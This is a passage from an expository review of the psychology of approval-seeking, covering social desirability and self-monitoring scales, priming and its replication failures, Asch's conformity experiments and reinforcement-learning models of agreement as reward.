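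The scale predicted verbal conditioning in three experiments by Crowne, Marlowe and their colleagues but not in three by other researchers, so the link is unreliable at best. Experiments with modest samples can miss a real effect, but a strong effect should have shown up more often.

*Commitment to social deprivation and verbal conditioning* comes nearer to the devaluation test because it varied how much approval people had gone without beforehand. The more deprived participants used the rewarded response more. This shows that the current value of approval matters, but participants still received approval during the measurement, so they could keep learning from it. In a closer copy of the rat experiment, people would first learn to say plural nouns for an experimenter's nods. They would then learn something that made that experimenter's opinion worthless to them, and the researchers would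 count their plural nouns while the experimenter no longer nodded.

### Wanting praise and fearing blame

Crowne and Marlowe came to think their scale also measured defensiveness, or the wish to protect a shaky self-image. Others thought it measured only defensiveness. *Social desirability, evaluative feedback, and concept attainment* (Barry, 1974) names Jacobson and Ford, and Ford and Hersen, as the main critics. Jacobson and Ford found that high scorers were no more sensitive to subtle social cues, which is odd if they are always looking for ways to please. Jacobson and Ford concluded that high scorers care about being judged but avoid judgement.

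In the ingratiator's formula, wanting praise makes $y$ large, while fearing blame makes $z$ large. If speaking up in a meeting has an even chance of going well, with 20 points gained for success and 10 lost for failure, the expected gain is 10 − 5 = 5, so it is worth speaking. Someone who fears blame three times as much has an expected gain of 10 − 15 = −5 and stays quiet. Someone who only craves praise would speak up even more readily.

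In 1967, Efran and Boylin offered people either a prominent part in a group discussion or a minor one with little chance of winning approval, and high scorers more often took the minor one. In an experiment by Barthel, people chose how far away to stand when throwing darts, and high scorers tended to pick a middle distance. Brown explains that standing too close would invite ridicule, while standing too far back would look like bragging. Strickland and Crowne found in 1963 that high scorers were also more likely to end psychotherapy early, perhaps because a patient has to admit to faults.

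Children showed a similar pattern. Virginia Crandall and her colleagues developed a children's version of the scale, and observers at a day camp rated how the children played. Girls with high scores joined in less with other children and withdrew when someone attacked them. Boys with high scores made fewer attempts at the sort of achievement that wins adult praise, and gave up sooner. Brown concludes that such children are mainly trying to avoid disapproval.

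Even so, children can break a rule like "never be hostile" when an adult approves. In 1964 Epstein studied children aged seven to twelve and said "good" when they used hostile verbs. Children with a high need for approval learned to use these more readily than neutral verbs, and were more aware of what was earning the praise. Those with a low need for approval did not learn to use the hostile verbs. People with a high need for approval usually deny any hostility, so sensitivity to a particular audience seems to have overridden a habit here.

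Barry tried to settle the dispute by having people solve concept problems under approving or critical feedback. He expected high scorers to do best with approval, but they did worse than the other groups, possibly because the praise distracted them. He also failed to create a neutral condition for comparison. Neutral feedback is hard to create, and may be impossible for people who worry about disapproval. Schultz describes earlier experiments by Buss and Buchwald in which the experimenter sometimes said "right" and sometimes said nothing, and the silence began to feel like "wrong".

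Fear of blame also makes habit harder to detect. An action's cached value falls when the action goes unrewarded, as when an employee praises the manager to get something in return and gets nothing. But for an employee who only wants to avoid a frown, praise succeeds whenever no frown comes, so its cached value stays high. After months of fruitless praise, this employee would carry on just like someone with a repetition habit. Because they never object to anything, they never discover that the manager wouldn't have minded.

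### Self-deception and impression management

Someone who claims never to have disliked anybody may be trying to impress whoever reads the answer, or may believe it. In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguished impression management, in which people describe themselves favourably for an audience, from self-deception, in which they believe the flattering description. When he analysed how several desirability scales related to one another, he found two clusters that fitted this division. The Marlowe-Crowne scale belonged partly to both.

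Paulhus later built a questionnaire with separate items for self-deception and impression management. The self-deception items are claims about having a sound mind, such as that one's first impressions of others are usually right. The impression-management items are claims about behaving well, such as that one never takes anything that belongs to someone else.

To test the division, Paulhus compared people who answered anonymously with people who answered publicly. Impression-management scores were higher in public, while self-deception scores depended much less on who would see the answers. His account predicts this, because people who claim a virtue for an audience's benefit should claim it less when there is no audience.

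*Evaluation apprehension, social desirability, and the interpretation of test correlations* reports on 63 Harvard and Radcliffe students who filled in the Marlowe-Crowne social desirability scale and a questionnaire about anxiety. Students who gave their names reported less anxiety than anonymous ones. Among the anonymous students, those with high desirability scores reported less anxiety, but this link was much weaker when the researchers gave them less reason to worry about being judged. The low anxiety reports seem to have come partly from students trying to make a good impression.

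The public test shows that people on average adjust their answers to an audience, but not that people with high scores adjust them more. Suppose Ann claims 4 virtues anonymously and 6 in public, while Ben claims 12 and 14. The audience adds two points to each score, but Ben leads by eight in both settings, so the audience doesn't explain his lead. He may be deceiving himself, or he may be unusually well behaved.

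Paulhus's division does not match the one between habit and tactic. An answer that stays the same without an audience could reflect sincere belief, or it could come from someone so used to giving the proper answer that they give it even when nobody will know. Researchers would need to see how quickly the answer changes once it no longer benefits the person.

### High scorers who mean it

Crowne and Marlowe complained that Edwards's scale couldn't distinguish students who hid their symptoms from students who had none. Critics later made much the same complaint about Crowne and Marlowe's own scale. People really do differ in how virtuous they are, as the encyclopedia article *Social-desirability bias* points out with the example of nuns and criminals, so a truthful nun could get a high score.

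In 1983 McCrae and Costa compared people's descriptions of themselves with their spouses' descriptions of them. Correcting the self-descriptions for scores on desirability scales made the two match less well in most cases, which suggests that the correction was removing accurate information and that the scales don't measure only distortion. De Vries, Zettler and Hilbig reported in 2014 that people with high impression-management scores also tended to be rated higher on honesty and humility, including by people who knew them well. Uziel had proposed in 2010 that such scores partly reflect self-control in dealing with others.

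Spouses and friends can be fooled too, so behaviour is better evidence. Zettler, Hilbig and two colleagues gave people a chance to cheat for money in 2015, and those with high impression-management scores cheated less. In tasks of this kind, participants typically roll a die or toss a coin in private and say whether they won. Researchers cannot tell who lied but can estimate how many did. If the honest chance of winning is $p$ and a share $q$ of people report a win, the estimated share of losers who lied is

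$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}.$$

If one person in six should win and one in three claims to have won, about a fifth of the losers lied. The share of losers who lie should be high in a group of frauds who gave spotless questionnaire answers and low in a group of scrupulous people.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses impression-management scores to catch fakers. Suppose that 20 of 100 job applicants exaggerate their virtues and another 20 are unusually scrupulous, and that three quarters of each group score above the cut-off. An employer who rejects everyone above it turns away 30 people, half of them among the most honest who applied. Some researchers discard questionnaires from high scorers or adjust their other answers, and the MMPI's standard scoring makes such an adjustment automatically. Crowne objected to this in his 1991 essay, arguing that how people present themselves is part of their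 personality and that leaving out defensive people only biases the sample. The same difficulty arises when researchers give personality questionnaires to language models, since a virtuous answer could be an accurate description of a model's usual conduct or what its training rewarded.

A high scorer's good conduct may depend on who is watching. Barry cites a 1968 study by Lanyon and Drotar in which people with high scores on the Marlowe-Crowne scale would cheat to please an experimenter who pressed them to. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about cheating for money, which came from a study that used a different scale and put no such pressure on anyone. People who follow rules to win approval have less reason to follow them when the person in the room wants them broken.

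## Self-monitoring and self-presentation without deliberation

Some people keep track of who is watching them, and adapt to it, far more than others. Snyder (1974), in *Self-monitoring of expressive behavior*, called this difference self-monitoring, the degree to which a person watches social cues and adjusts expressive behaviour, such as tone of voice and facial expression, to suit them. Self-monitoring is distinct from need for approval, which is how much someone wants to be thought well of. It seems at first to describe people who are tactical by temperament.

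### What high scorers do

*Self-Presentation* (2013), a textbook chapter, includes Snyder's questionnaire of 25 true-or-false statements and its scoring. Respondents get a point for agreeing that they would probably make a good actor or that they may act friendly towards people they dislike, and for denying that their behaviour usually expresses what they really feel. A score of 13 or more counts as high.

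Snyder checked the scale against other evidence. Professional actors averaged about 18 and hospitalised psychiatric patients about 10. High scorers were better at conveying an emotion on demand with their face and voice. They also looked up other students' answers more often when they had to describe themselves.

Suppose an acquaintance says she loved a film that you disliked. According to the textbook chapter, high self-monitors are more likely than low self-monitors to claim they liked it. They also tend to have different friends for different activities, playing sport with one and talking politics with another, so few people see more than one version of them.

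In 1991 psychologists secretly filmed 38 people who had just won a competition, both alone and beside two supposed competitors who were working with the experimenters. Only high self-monitors hid their happiness from the competitors. They may have predicted that gloating would make them unpopular, or they may have learned long ago to keep a straight face around people who have just lost, but the film doesn't show which.

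### Two traits in one score

Lennox and Wolfe argued in 1984 that Snyder's scale mixed social skill with social anxiety. They built a 13-item scale to measure how well people notice others' expressions and can modify their own behaviour. A separate scale, concern for appropriateness, measured how much people behave differently in different company and compare themselves with others. People who scored high on this second scale tended to be socially anxious. Lennox later distinguished acquisitive self-monitoring, adjusting one's behaviour to gain status or other rewards, from protective self-monitoring, adjusting it to avoid disapproval.

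Gangestad and Snyder (2000), in *Self-monitoring*, defended treating self-monitoring as a single trait, based on how the scale related to behaviour and other outside measures. Wilmot, Kostal and colleagues (2015), in *Using Item Response Theory to Develop Measures of Acquisitive and Protective Self-Monitoring*, re-examined the question using answers from 13,563 Facebook users and 709 American homeowners. The items formed two main clusters, and the correlation between the underlying traits was only 0.03 in both samples. Whether someone adjusts their behaviour to get ahead is therefore almost no help in predicting whether they also adjust it to stay out of trouble.

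Among the Facebook users, total scores correlated at 0.78 with the acquisitive items and 0.56 with the protective ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in total scores associated with each cluster, about 61% and 31%. For a shortened 18-item version, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.34, and the shares about 79% and 12%. Researchers who used different versions were therefore measuring noticeably different mixtures of the two.

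The content of the items matters even more for approval-seeking. Wilmot and colleagues kept six acquisitive items, about making impromptu speeches, acting, being the centre of attention, considering a career as an entertainer, playing charades and keeping the jokes going at a party. None of these is about changing anything to suit a particular listener, whereas one of the best protective items is about becoming what others expect in order to be liked. The researchers dropped perhaps the most direct item on approval-seeking, about changing one's opinions to please someone, because it distinguished so poorly between respondents.

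This changes the meaning of one of the best-known findings about self-monitoring, that high scorers do well at work. In the encyclopedia entry *Self-Monitoring Scale*, Wilmot describes a meta-analysis in which total scores correlated with promotions, job offers and emerging as a leader. The acquisitive items accounted for all of these correlations, while protective self-monitoring was either unrelated or negatively related to the outcomes. Wilmot concludes that acquisitive self-monitoring is practically the same as a broad trait combining extraversion with openness to new experience. In a later meta-analysis, *Do Chameleons Lead Better*, Lei and colleagues (2023) doubt that self-monitoring correlates with leadership in general and find that the relationship depends on the scale used.

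The people who won promotions seem to have been outgoing performers. Those who said they become whatever others expect gained nothing at work, so the promotions are not good evidence that adapting to an audience helps people advance. If these people keep adapting anyway, that isn't necessarily habit, because they were probably trying to avoid disapproval rather than win promotion.

Gangestad and Snyder also claimed in 1985 that people fall into two classes, high and low self-monitors. Wilmot (2015), in *A contemporary taxometric analysis of the latent structure of self-monitoring*, retested this claim on the original 1,918 people and another 2,951, and found that the evidence favoured differences of degree. A cut-off score of 13 can therefore separate people who differ by a single answer, and "chameleon" describes people at one end of a range.

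### Wanting to impress, and working out how

A questionnaire score gives little idea of how someone adapts. Leary and Kowalski (1990), in *Impression Management*, divided the process into two steps. A person first becomes motivated to make an impression, then constructs it by choosing an image and a way to convey it. A shy guest may take only the first step, wanting badly to seem witty but saying nothing all evening.

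Leary and Kowalski thought motivation depended on how relevant the impression is to the person's goals, how valuable those goals are, and how far the person's current image falls short of the one they want. Relevance and value correspond roughly to $p$ and $y$ in the ingratiator's calculation, but the shortfall is new. An employee who believes the manager already considers them loyal has little reason to add a compliment, even if the promotion is worth as much as ever, whereas someone with a repetition habit would add it anyway.

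The shortfall also produces behaviour that is hard to explain as a bid for external rewards. People who fail in front of one person often present themselves more favourably to someone else who doesn't know about the failure, even though they have no reputation to repair with that person. Leary and Kowalski suggest that they are repairing their own self-esteem. If so, a stranger's good opinion can be worth having even when the stranger has no rewards to offer.

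For the second step, constructing the impression, they listed five influences: how people see themselves, who they would like to be or avoid being, the role they occupy, what the audience values, and what the audience already thinks of them. A 1975 experiment by Schlenker illustrates how finely people can construct an impression. He led participants to expect that they would do very well or very badly on a test, then had them describe their ability to people who either would or would not learn the result. Self-descriptions were favourable in three of the four conditions, with averages between 0.17 and 0.30 on a scale where zero was neutral. The average fell to −0.49 only when participants expected to do badly and knew the audience would find out.

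Schlenker and Leary later asked people to judge such claims, and the caution turned out to be wise. Judges particularly disliked students who had claimed high ability and then done badly. But when the judges didn't know the result, they rated students as more competent the more ability they claimed (7.2 for high, 5.6 for medium and 3.9 for low). Schlenker's participants had therefore boasted when it was likely to work, because nobody could check. They adjusted their claims to a check that had not yet happened, which looks like planning, although past experience could again have taught them the same caution.

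Leary and Kowalski thought people usually go through these steps without deliberation. In their account, people mostly monitor others' reactions without attending to them, and start paying attention when a reaction is especially good or bad. Employees entering the boss's office may tuck in their shirts, run a hand through their hair and smile without noticing. *Nonverbal Behavior and Self Presentation* (1992), a review of research on expression and gesture, similarly describes people's control of their expressions as pervasive but not always conscious or successful.

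Leary and Kowalski add that a public habit can become strong enough to carry over into private. That resembles a failed devaluation test, because the act continues where it can't win approval. But being alone isn't sufficient evidence of habit, since someone who checks their hair in the mirror may be about to leave the house. The evidence is clear only if they are staying in for the evening and expect no visitors.

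### What takes attention

If some self-presentation is well practised, it should take less attention than self-presentation that goes against a person's habits. In the late 1980s, Paulhus and his colleagues proposed that people have an "automatic egotism", an immediate tendency to describe themselves very favourably, and that a more balanced description takes effort and comes later.

In 1989, Baumeister, Hutton and Tice looked for side effects of that effort. They interviewed people in pairs after telling one member of each pair to come across as either modest or self-enhancing and giving the other no instructions. Those told to be modest later remembered less of the conversation than those told to talk themselves up. Both groups were following an instruction, so following one can't explain the difference. Modesty apparently took more effort because most people already talk themselves up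 with strangers.

The uninstructed partners drifted towards the same tone, modest with a modest partner and boastful with a boastful one. The instructed partners didn't realise how much they had influenced them. Someone who mistakes a response to their own behaviour for the other person's character will have trouble predicting what that person likes, so deliberate effort doesn't guarantee good tactics.

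By comparing strangers with friends, Tice and three colleagues found in 1995 that people remember a conversation less well when they depart from their usual manner with that audience. People are normally more modest with friends, and boasting to friends impaired their memory of the conversation, which ruled out the explanation that modesty is simply harder work than boasting.

This is some of the best evidence available, and it makes the distinction between habit and tactic less clear. People's effortless behaviour differs between friends and strangers, so they can adapt to an audience without a fresh calculation. The rats that pressed the correct lever for each signal did something similar. To show habit in the strict sense, the researchers would have had to make the friend's or stranger's opinion worthless and see whether people still behaved in their usual way.

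### Priming and its replication record

Other psychologists tried to show that self-presentation can begin without any decision. They used priming, which means exposing someone to a word, picture or other cue and looking for its effect on what they do next. Tyler (2012) reported three such experiments in *Triggering Self-Presentation Efforts Outside of People's Conscious Awareness*. Participants who received the cues presented themselves much as others did when told to make an impression, and were unaware that anything had prompted them.

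Even taken at face value, this would not establish a habit. Bargh, Schwader and colleagues argue in *Automaticity in social-cognitive processes* (2012) that a situation can activate a goal, which then guides behaviour without the person's awareness. People who behave like instructed participants could be acting on such a goal or out of habit.

The larger problem is the method's replication record. In its most famous demonstration, published in 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age. Those students then took about a second longer than others to walk about ten metres down a corridor. They ran the experiment twice, with only 30 participants each time. In 2012 Doyen and three colleagues repeated the procedure with 120 people, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no difference in walking time. In a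 second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking, and the slowing reappeared only in those experimenters' sessions.

A larger project was similarly disappointing. It tested a 1998 experiment that had suggested people do better at a trivia quiz after imagining a professor than after imagining a football hooligan. Twenty-three laboratories ran the test on almost 4,500 people, and their combined results, reported in 2018, showed an average advantage of 0.14 percentage points, which is effectively nothing.

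Defenders of priming can cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Weingarten and colleagues, which pooled 133 studies in which people encountered words incidentally. It found an average effect on behaviour of about a third of a standard deviation, and a larger effect when participants valued the goal that the words suggested. However, successful experiments are easier to publish than failures, and averaging doesn't correct for flaws that many of the studies share.

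Bargh and colleagues considered the effect of priming on behaviour well established. They cited further experiments in which words about old age slowed only highly self-conscious people, or mainly people who liked the elderly. These limits may be real, but each added condition makes the claim harder to refute, because researchers can always blame a failed replication on having the wrong participants. Doyen and colleagues (2016) compared research on priming in cognitive and social psychology and identified three points of conflict between the fields: whether the effects replicate, whether participants are really unaware, and what process produces the effects.

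If participants walk slowly when the experimenter expects it, some may be picking up on what the experimenter hopes to see and doing it. They would then be seeking the experimenter's approval, and the printed words would be a distraction. Asking participants whether they noticed doesn't solve the problem because, as with verbal conditioning, people who want to please a psychologist may tactfully say no.

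So Tyler's three experiments only weakly support the idea that a passing cue can set off self-presentation as effectively as an instruction. There is better evidence that people often present themselves with little thought. It comes from the memory experiments, which used explicit instructions and real conversation partners rather than priming. Schlenker's evidence of careful adjustment doesn't involve priming either.

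### Copying without noticing

People in conversation often copy one another's posture and gestures. In 1999 Chartrand and Bargh had a confederate, someone secretly working with the experimenters, either copy participants' mannerisms or sit neutrally. Participants who had been copied liked the confederate more, with an average rating of 6.62 on a nine-point scale, against 5.91 from the others. Mimicry therefore fits the definition of approval-seeking, since it tends to make people like the mimic whether or not the mimic intends it.

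Lakin and Chartrand tested in 2003 whether people mimic others more when they want to be liked. They openly gave some participants the goal of getting along with another person, and tried to prime the same goal in others with words flashed too briefly to read. Participants then watched a video of a woman who kept touching her face. Both groups touched their own faces more than a control group did. In a second experiment, people who had tried and failed to get along with one person mimicked the next person more. Bargh and colleagues write that people left out of a shared activity also mimic more afterwards, and that mimicry tends to disappear with members of a rival or unfamiliar group.

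The result from the flashed words is open to the same doubts as other priming research, but the result from the openly instructed group isn't, because those participants knew they wanted to get along. That result still supports the claim that people can serve a conscious aim through behaviour they don't notice, in this case the movements of their hands.

In 2003, Cheng and Chartrand studied self-monitoring and mimicry without priming participants with words. Participants worked with a confederate who shook her foot or touched her face. In one study, the researchers varied whether participants believed she was a fellow student, and so a peer. In the other, they varied whether she had power over the participants. High self-monitors copied her movements more when they thought she was a peer or when she had power over them, while low self-monitors copied her about the same amount in each case.

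This pattern resembles the one in Jones's experiments on supervisors with discretion, except that nobody seems to have chosen it. A simpler explanation is that people may look more closely at someone who has power over them, and could copy that person's gestures more often just because they see them more often, with no goal involved. An experimenter could test this by tracking participants' gaze and comparing those who watched the partner equally. The original experiments were also small by current standards, and larger replications by other laboratories would make the findings more convincing.

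### A habit of being tactical

A lasting readiness to adapt to others could combine habit and tactic, with the person adapting out of habit but working out how to do it each time. A driver might similarly check a map out of habit before every journey, even one to the corner shop, but still plan each route. A high self-monitor may work out what will please each new person without ever considering whether pleasing them is worth the effort.

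To test whether someone adapts to an audience out of habit or as a tactic, one would have to make adapting pointless and see whether it stopped. Strangers whom the person will never meet again would be a better audience than an office where everyone rewards candour, because becoming candid there would be another adaptation, while the strangers can't offer promotions or future favours. But if Leary and Kowalski are right about self-esteem, a stranger's smile still has some value, and someone who keeps adapting may be enjoying it.

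In Cheng and Chartrand's results, high self-monitors copied their partner less when the partner was neither a peer nor powerful, which counts against the idea that they adapt indiscriminately. On this one measure, low self-monitors behaved more habitually, because their copying didn't change with the partner's position. But the researchers classified people by a single self-monitoring score, so the participants who copied the powerful partner may have been confident performers hoping to win her over or anxious people hoping not to annoy her.

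## Conformity to a group in people

Someone who copies a partner's foot-shaking gives up nothing, but going along with a group sometimes means saying something that looks plainly false. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch measured how often people would do this.

### Judging lines in company

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) seated a male student with a group of usually seven to nine others. In each round, they looked at a line and said aloud, in turn, which of three other lines had the same length. The student spoke second to last. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was at least three quarters of an inch too long or too short.

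When 37 students judged the lines without hearing anyone else, they made mistakes 0.7% of the time. The 123 students who faced the group made mistakes in 36.8% of the rounds in which the group was wrong. About a quarter of them never gave in, and about as many gave in eight or more times. Strickland and Crowne later adapted the experiment, and AI researchers have tried versions of it on language models.

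Nobody offered the students anything for agreeing with the group. Asch had told the other members not to look at each student or act surprised, and the experimenter showed neither pleasure nor displeasure. If the students hoped to win approval or avoid disapproval, they were relying on their own expectations of how others would react.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reports the reasons people gave afterwards for going along with the group. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Some went along so as "not to spoil your results", which suggests that they were trying to please the experimenter more than the group. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a personal defect, which they tried to hide. Everyone who gave in underestimated how often they had done so.

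If students conformed as a tactic to keep the approval of people who mattered to them, they should have conformed more among friends. At one of the three colleges, the group often included the student's friends and acquaintances. Students there made mistakes 33.4% of the time, compared with 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two. The differences weren't statistically significant, and this college also made a point of teaching independence, so the comparison is only weak evidence that conforming wasn't a tactic.

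### Gaining and losing an ally

Asch found that students made only a quarter as many mistakes when one other person gave the right answers. This ally might have helped by confirming what the student saw or by making it less lonely to disagree. To separate these explanations, Asch had one member of the group choose a line even further from the truth than the majority's. Students then made mistakes only 9% of the time, about as rarely as with a truthful ally.

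This dissenter couldn't have confirmed the right answer. He showed that disagreement was possible, which would reduce the social pressure, and that people in the room could see the lines differently, which would make the majority's answer less convincing as evidence. So the experiment rules out simple confirmation, but it doesn't show that students cared only about fitting in.

In another version, a truthful ally changed sides after six rounds. While he was on the student's side, 18 of 27 students made no mistakes. Once he joined the majority, the students gave in about as often as those who had never had an ally. When he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, mistakes increased less.

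People hardly changed how often they conformed when they kept facing the same majority. Asch tripled the number of rounds with wrong answers to 36 for 19 students, who averaged 4.1 mistakes in the first 12 of these rounds, 4.7 in the second 12 and 4.8 in the third. Nobody who held out for the first eight rounds gave in later. Asch thought the students felt committed to the course they had first taken.

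A cached-value learner might be expected to stop giving in after repeatedly gaining nothing from it, but 36 rounds may be too few, and someone who gives in to avoid ridicule is rewarded whenever no ridicule follows. The students' quick change when an ally defected is harder to explain as a repetition habit, because they had just practised disagreeing with the majority. They might have reconsidered, or they might have responded to a familiar cue, since most people have faced a unanimous group before.

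One small experiment counts against the idea that people conform through careful planning. Asch told 11 students that he would later measure the lines with a ruler and show everyone which answers were right. Their error rate was 36.7%, almost exactly the same as without the warning. Schlenker's participants, by contrast, had toned down their boasts when they expected the audience to learn their results. Asch's students may have had less reason to change their answers, because the rest of the group would be shown to be wrong too, and because knowing about a later measurement didn't help them choose an answer if they doubted their own eyes. Still, several of those who went along with the group said they hadn't thought about the ruler.

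### Acceptance and evidence

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Under normative influence, people conform to meet someone's expectations, and they feel good when they succeed and bad when they fail. Under informational influence, people accept what others say as evidence about the world. For example, a tourist may follow a crowd out of a station only because they think the crowd knows where the exit is.

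Informational influence, in which people agree with a group because they take its view as evidence of what is true, makes approval-seeking harder to study. Agreement tends to please people whatever the reason for it, so it can count as approval-seeking behaviour even when the person agreeing doesn't care about being liked.

To separate the two influences, Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with 101 students and changed who could see their answers. Some sat face to face with three people working for the experimenters. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights on a panel showed what they took to be the other participants' answers. In one anonymous version, the experimenters also promised theatre tickets to the five of twenty groups that made the fewest mistakes. Each student made two series of judgements, one with the lines in view and one from memory, and faced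 wrong answers 24 times in all.

| Condition | Mean mistakes out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 30% |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 25% |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | 12.47 | 52% |
| Own judgement written on paper first, either setting | 1.4 to 2.5 | 6–11% |

Anonymity reduced conformity, as expected from normative influence. Deutsch and Gerard thought the effect would have been larger if everyone had understood the arrangement, since questionnaires showed that many students didn't realise the others couldn't identify them.

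The group prize more than doubled the number of mistakes, even though each mistake made the group less likely to win. Seven of the 15 students in the prize condition said they had felt an obligation to the others, and nobody mentioned one in the anonymous condition without a prize. The seven may have been trying to be good teammates. However, a student who doubts their own eyes has more reason to trust three teammates when a mistake would hurt everyone's chances, so the prize could also have strengthened informational influence.

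People were much more independent when they wrote down an answer before hearing the others. They were somewhat more independent even when they wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each round, so that nobody would know what they had written. Deutsch and Gerard also counted the wish to live up to one's own expectations as normative influence. They suggested that these expectations grow out of past approval, for example from parents who praised a child for being self-reliant. If so, even refusing to conform could be a habit learned through approval.

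Group size also offers a clue about why people conform. Asch's students made mistakes 3.6% of the time with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. Larger groups, of up to 15, had little further effect. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) describes an argument by Campbell and Fairey that if people treat others as evidence, the first person to disagree should matter most, because later people mostly repeat the same information. If people fear standing out, the second and third should matter more, because disagreeing with three people is more awkward than disagreeing with one.

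Asch's numbers look more like an effect of fear of standing out, but the second and third people to give a wrong answer could also add a lot of evidence. One person who misjudges a line may just have poor eyesight, while three people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Bond's meta-analysis of 125 experiments with Asch's lines found that the effect of group size depended on whether people answered publicly or privately. A single process is unlikely to have produced both patterns.

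### What remains in private

Asch also tested private answers. He had 14 students arrive late, so they had to write their answers down while the rest of the group spoke aloud. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the rate among students who answered publicly.

This is good evidence that much of the conformity depended on having an audience. The students heard the same wrong answers from the same sort of group, so they had the same evidence about the lines. The only difference was whether the group would hear them disagree. An ingratiator would calculate that an answer the group never hears has no chance of pleasing it, and the students adjusted without having to learn this by trial and error.

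This result doesn't prove that the students were using a tactic, because past experience could have taught them a separate habit for each situation, agreeing aloud and being accurate on paper. The same was true of the men who worked under different kinds of supervisor. A stronger test would have people answer aloud both times and change only how much the listeners' opinion mattered to them.

Some students still made mistakes when writing their answers, and informational influence is the obvious explanation. Another is that the answers weren't really private. Thirteen of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's. They denied that this had affected them, but Asch gave their denials little weight. A third possibility is a habit of agreeing that continues even when there is nobody to please. One student in the main experiment recalled marking Dewey on a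 student ballot although he preferred Truman, because he thought most people wanted Dewey.

The students' mistakes help to choose between these explanations. In half of the rounds, the group picked the worst of the three lines. Nobody in the group picked the other wrong line, which was between that one and the correct one. When students who answered aloud made a mistake in such a round, they usually joined the group. Those who wrote their answers made ten mistakes in these rounds, and picked the line in between every time. That answer agreed with nobody, so a habit of agreeing would be an odd explanation for it. People who gave some weight to their own eyes and some to the group might choose it, although the students could also have been trying to look less out of step to the experimenter.

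### Agreement as a reward

People sometimes conform when no one seems able to thank them for it, so several researchers have proposed that agreement is rewarding in itself. *A neurobiological perspective on social influence* (Duerler, Vollenweider and Preller, 2022) reviews this idea and describes conformity as a form of reinforcement learning. An influential source for this view is a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Klucharev and colleagues compared people's judgements, such as how attractive a face is, with those of a group.

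Klucharev and colleagues interpreted disagreement with the group as a reinforcement-learning error signal. In the rule for updating a cached value, the error is $r - V$, the reward someone gets minus the reward they expected. On this account, finding that others disagree is like getting less reward than expected, and the person corrects the error by moving towards the group. Conformity would then be a case of cached-value control, with agreement as the reward.

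The brain evidence comes largely from the ventral striatum, which becomes active when people receive rewards such as money. But Mistry and Liljeholm (2019), in *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity*, point out that such regions also respond to things that are merely surprising. People might also move towards a group's opinion to be more accurate, without finding agreement pleasant. Mistry and Liljeholm therefore looked for signs of reward in behaviour.

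In the first experiment, 30 students learned how often each of six slots on a game board paid an imaginary dollar. They then chose between pairs of slots after seeing the choices of six supposed previous gamblers, which a computer had generated. When two slots were equally good, students chose the more popular one 66% of the time. They were also more willing to choose a worse slot if most of the gamblers had picked it. In the model that best fitted their choices, agreeing with everyone was worth an average of about 39 imaginary cents, with large differences between people.

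The second experiment tested whether the value of agreement would transfer to something associated with it, as casino chips take on the value of money. Another 30 students watched six named and coloured icons, each representing a gambler. Three gamblers always sided with the majority and three always went against it. The students then rated how likeable the gamblers were on a scale from 0 to 10. Average ratings were between 6.2 and 6.9 for those who sided with the majority, and between 3.7 and 3.9 for the dissenters. How much money a gambler's choices were worth had no significant effect on these ratings.

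This fits the reward account, but the gamblers had names and records of choices, so students may have thought that one who always opposed the majority was foolish or contrary. The students were also watching other people agree, which isn't the same as being rewarded for agreeing themselves. Mistry and Liljeholm mention a related experiment that avoids this problem, in which people preferred courtrooms where their own verdict had matched the jury's. But they may have preferred those courtrooms because they thought the juries had reached the right verdict.

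### Three ways to learn from a group

Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, tested the idea again with real money, real players and a more neutral cue. In their two studies, 359 people played online in groups of three. In each round, all three players chose between the same two abstract shapes. They then saw one another's choices and what both shapes paid, and anyone who picked the lower-paying shape got nothing.

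Both shapes in a round had the same average payoff, and all the players saw the same results, so nobody had private knowledge that would make their choice worth following. A player might still have treated the others' agreement as a hint, but it would have been a poor one.

After each choice, a background colour appeared behind both shapes. One colour accompanied wins when all three players had agreed, and another accompanied wins when both other players had chosen differently. Losses had their own colours, assigned in the same way. If agreement is rewarding, players should come to like the colours that accompany it. Copying alone would not produce this change, because a colour behind both shapes doesn't mark either as the one to copy.

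Mauter and Liljeholm compared three rules for how players might update the score $V$ that they give a shape. In a slightly simplified notation, a player who cares only about money follows

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(m - V).$$

A player who also finds agreement rewarding follows

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(m + \gamma c - V).$$

A player who learns from money but also copies others follows

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(m - V_m) + \beta\,(c - V_c).$$

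Here $m$ is the payoff in dollars, and $c$ is the number of other players (0, 1 or 2) who made the same choice. As before, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning from rewards, and $\gamma$ is the pleasure, in dollars, that a player gets from each person who agrees. In the imitation rule, $\beta$ is the speed of copying, and $V_m$ and $V_c$ are the parts of the score that come from money and from copying.

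Suppose a shape has a score of 3, all of it from money. A player chooses it, as do both other players, and it loses, so $m = 0$ and $c = 2$. Let $\alpha = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.13$, which are close to the averages in the first study.

- **Money only:** 3 + 0.05 × (0 − 3) = 2.85.
- **Social reward:** 3 + 0.05 × (0 + 0.16 − 3) = 2.86.
- **Imitation:** 3 + 0.05 × (0 − 3) + 0.13 × (2 − 0) = 3.11.

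The loss lowers the score under the first two rules, though agreement makes the drop very slightly smaller under the social-reward rule. Under the imitation rule, the score rises despite the loss. If both of the others had chosen the other shape, $c$ would be 0 and all three rules would give 2.85.

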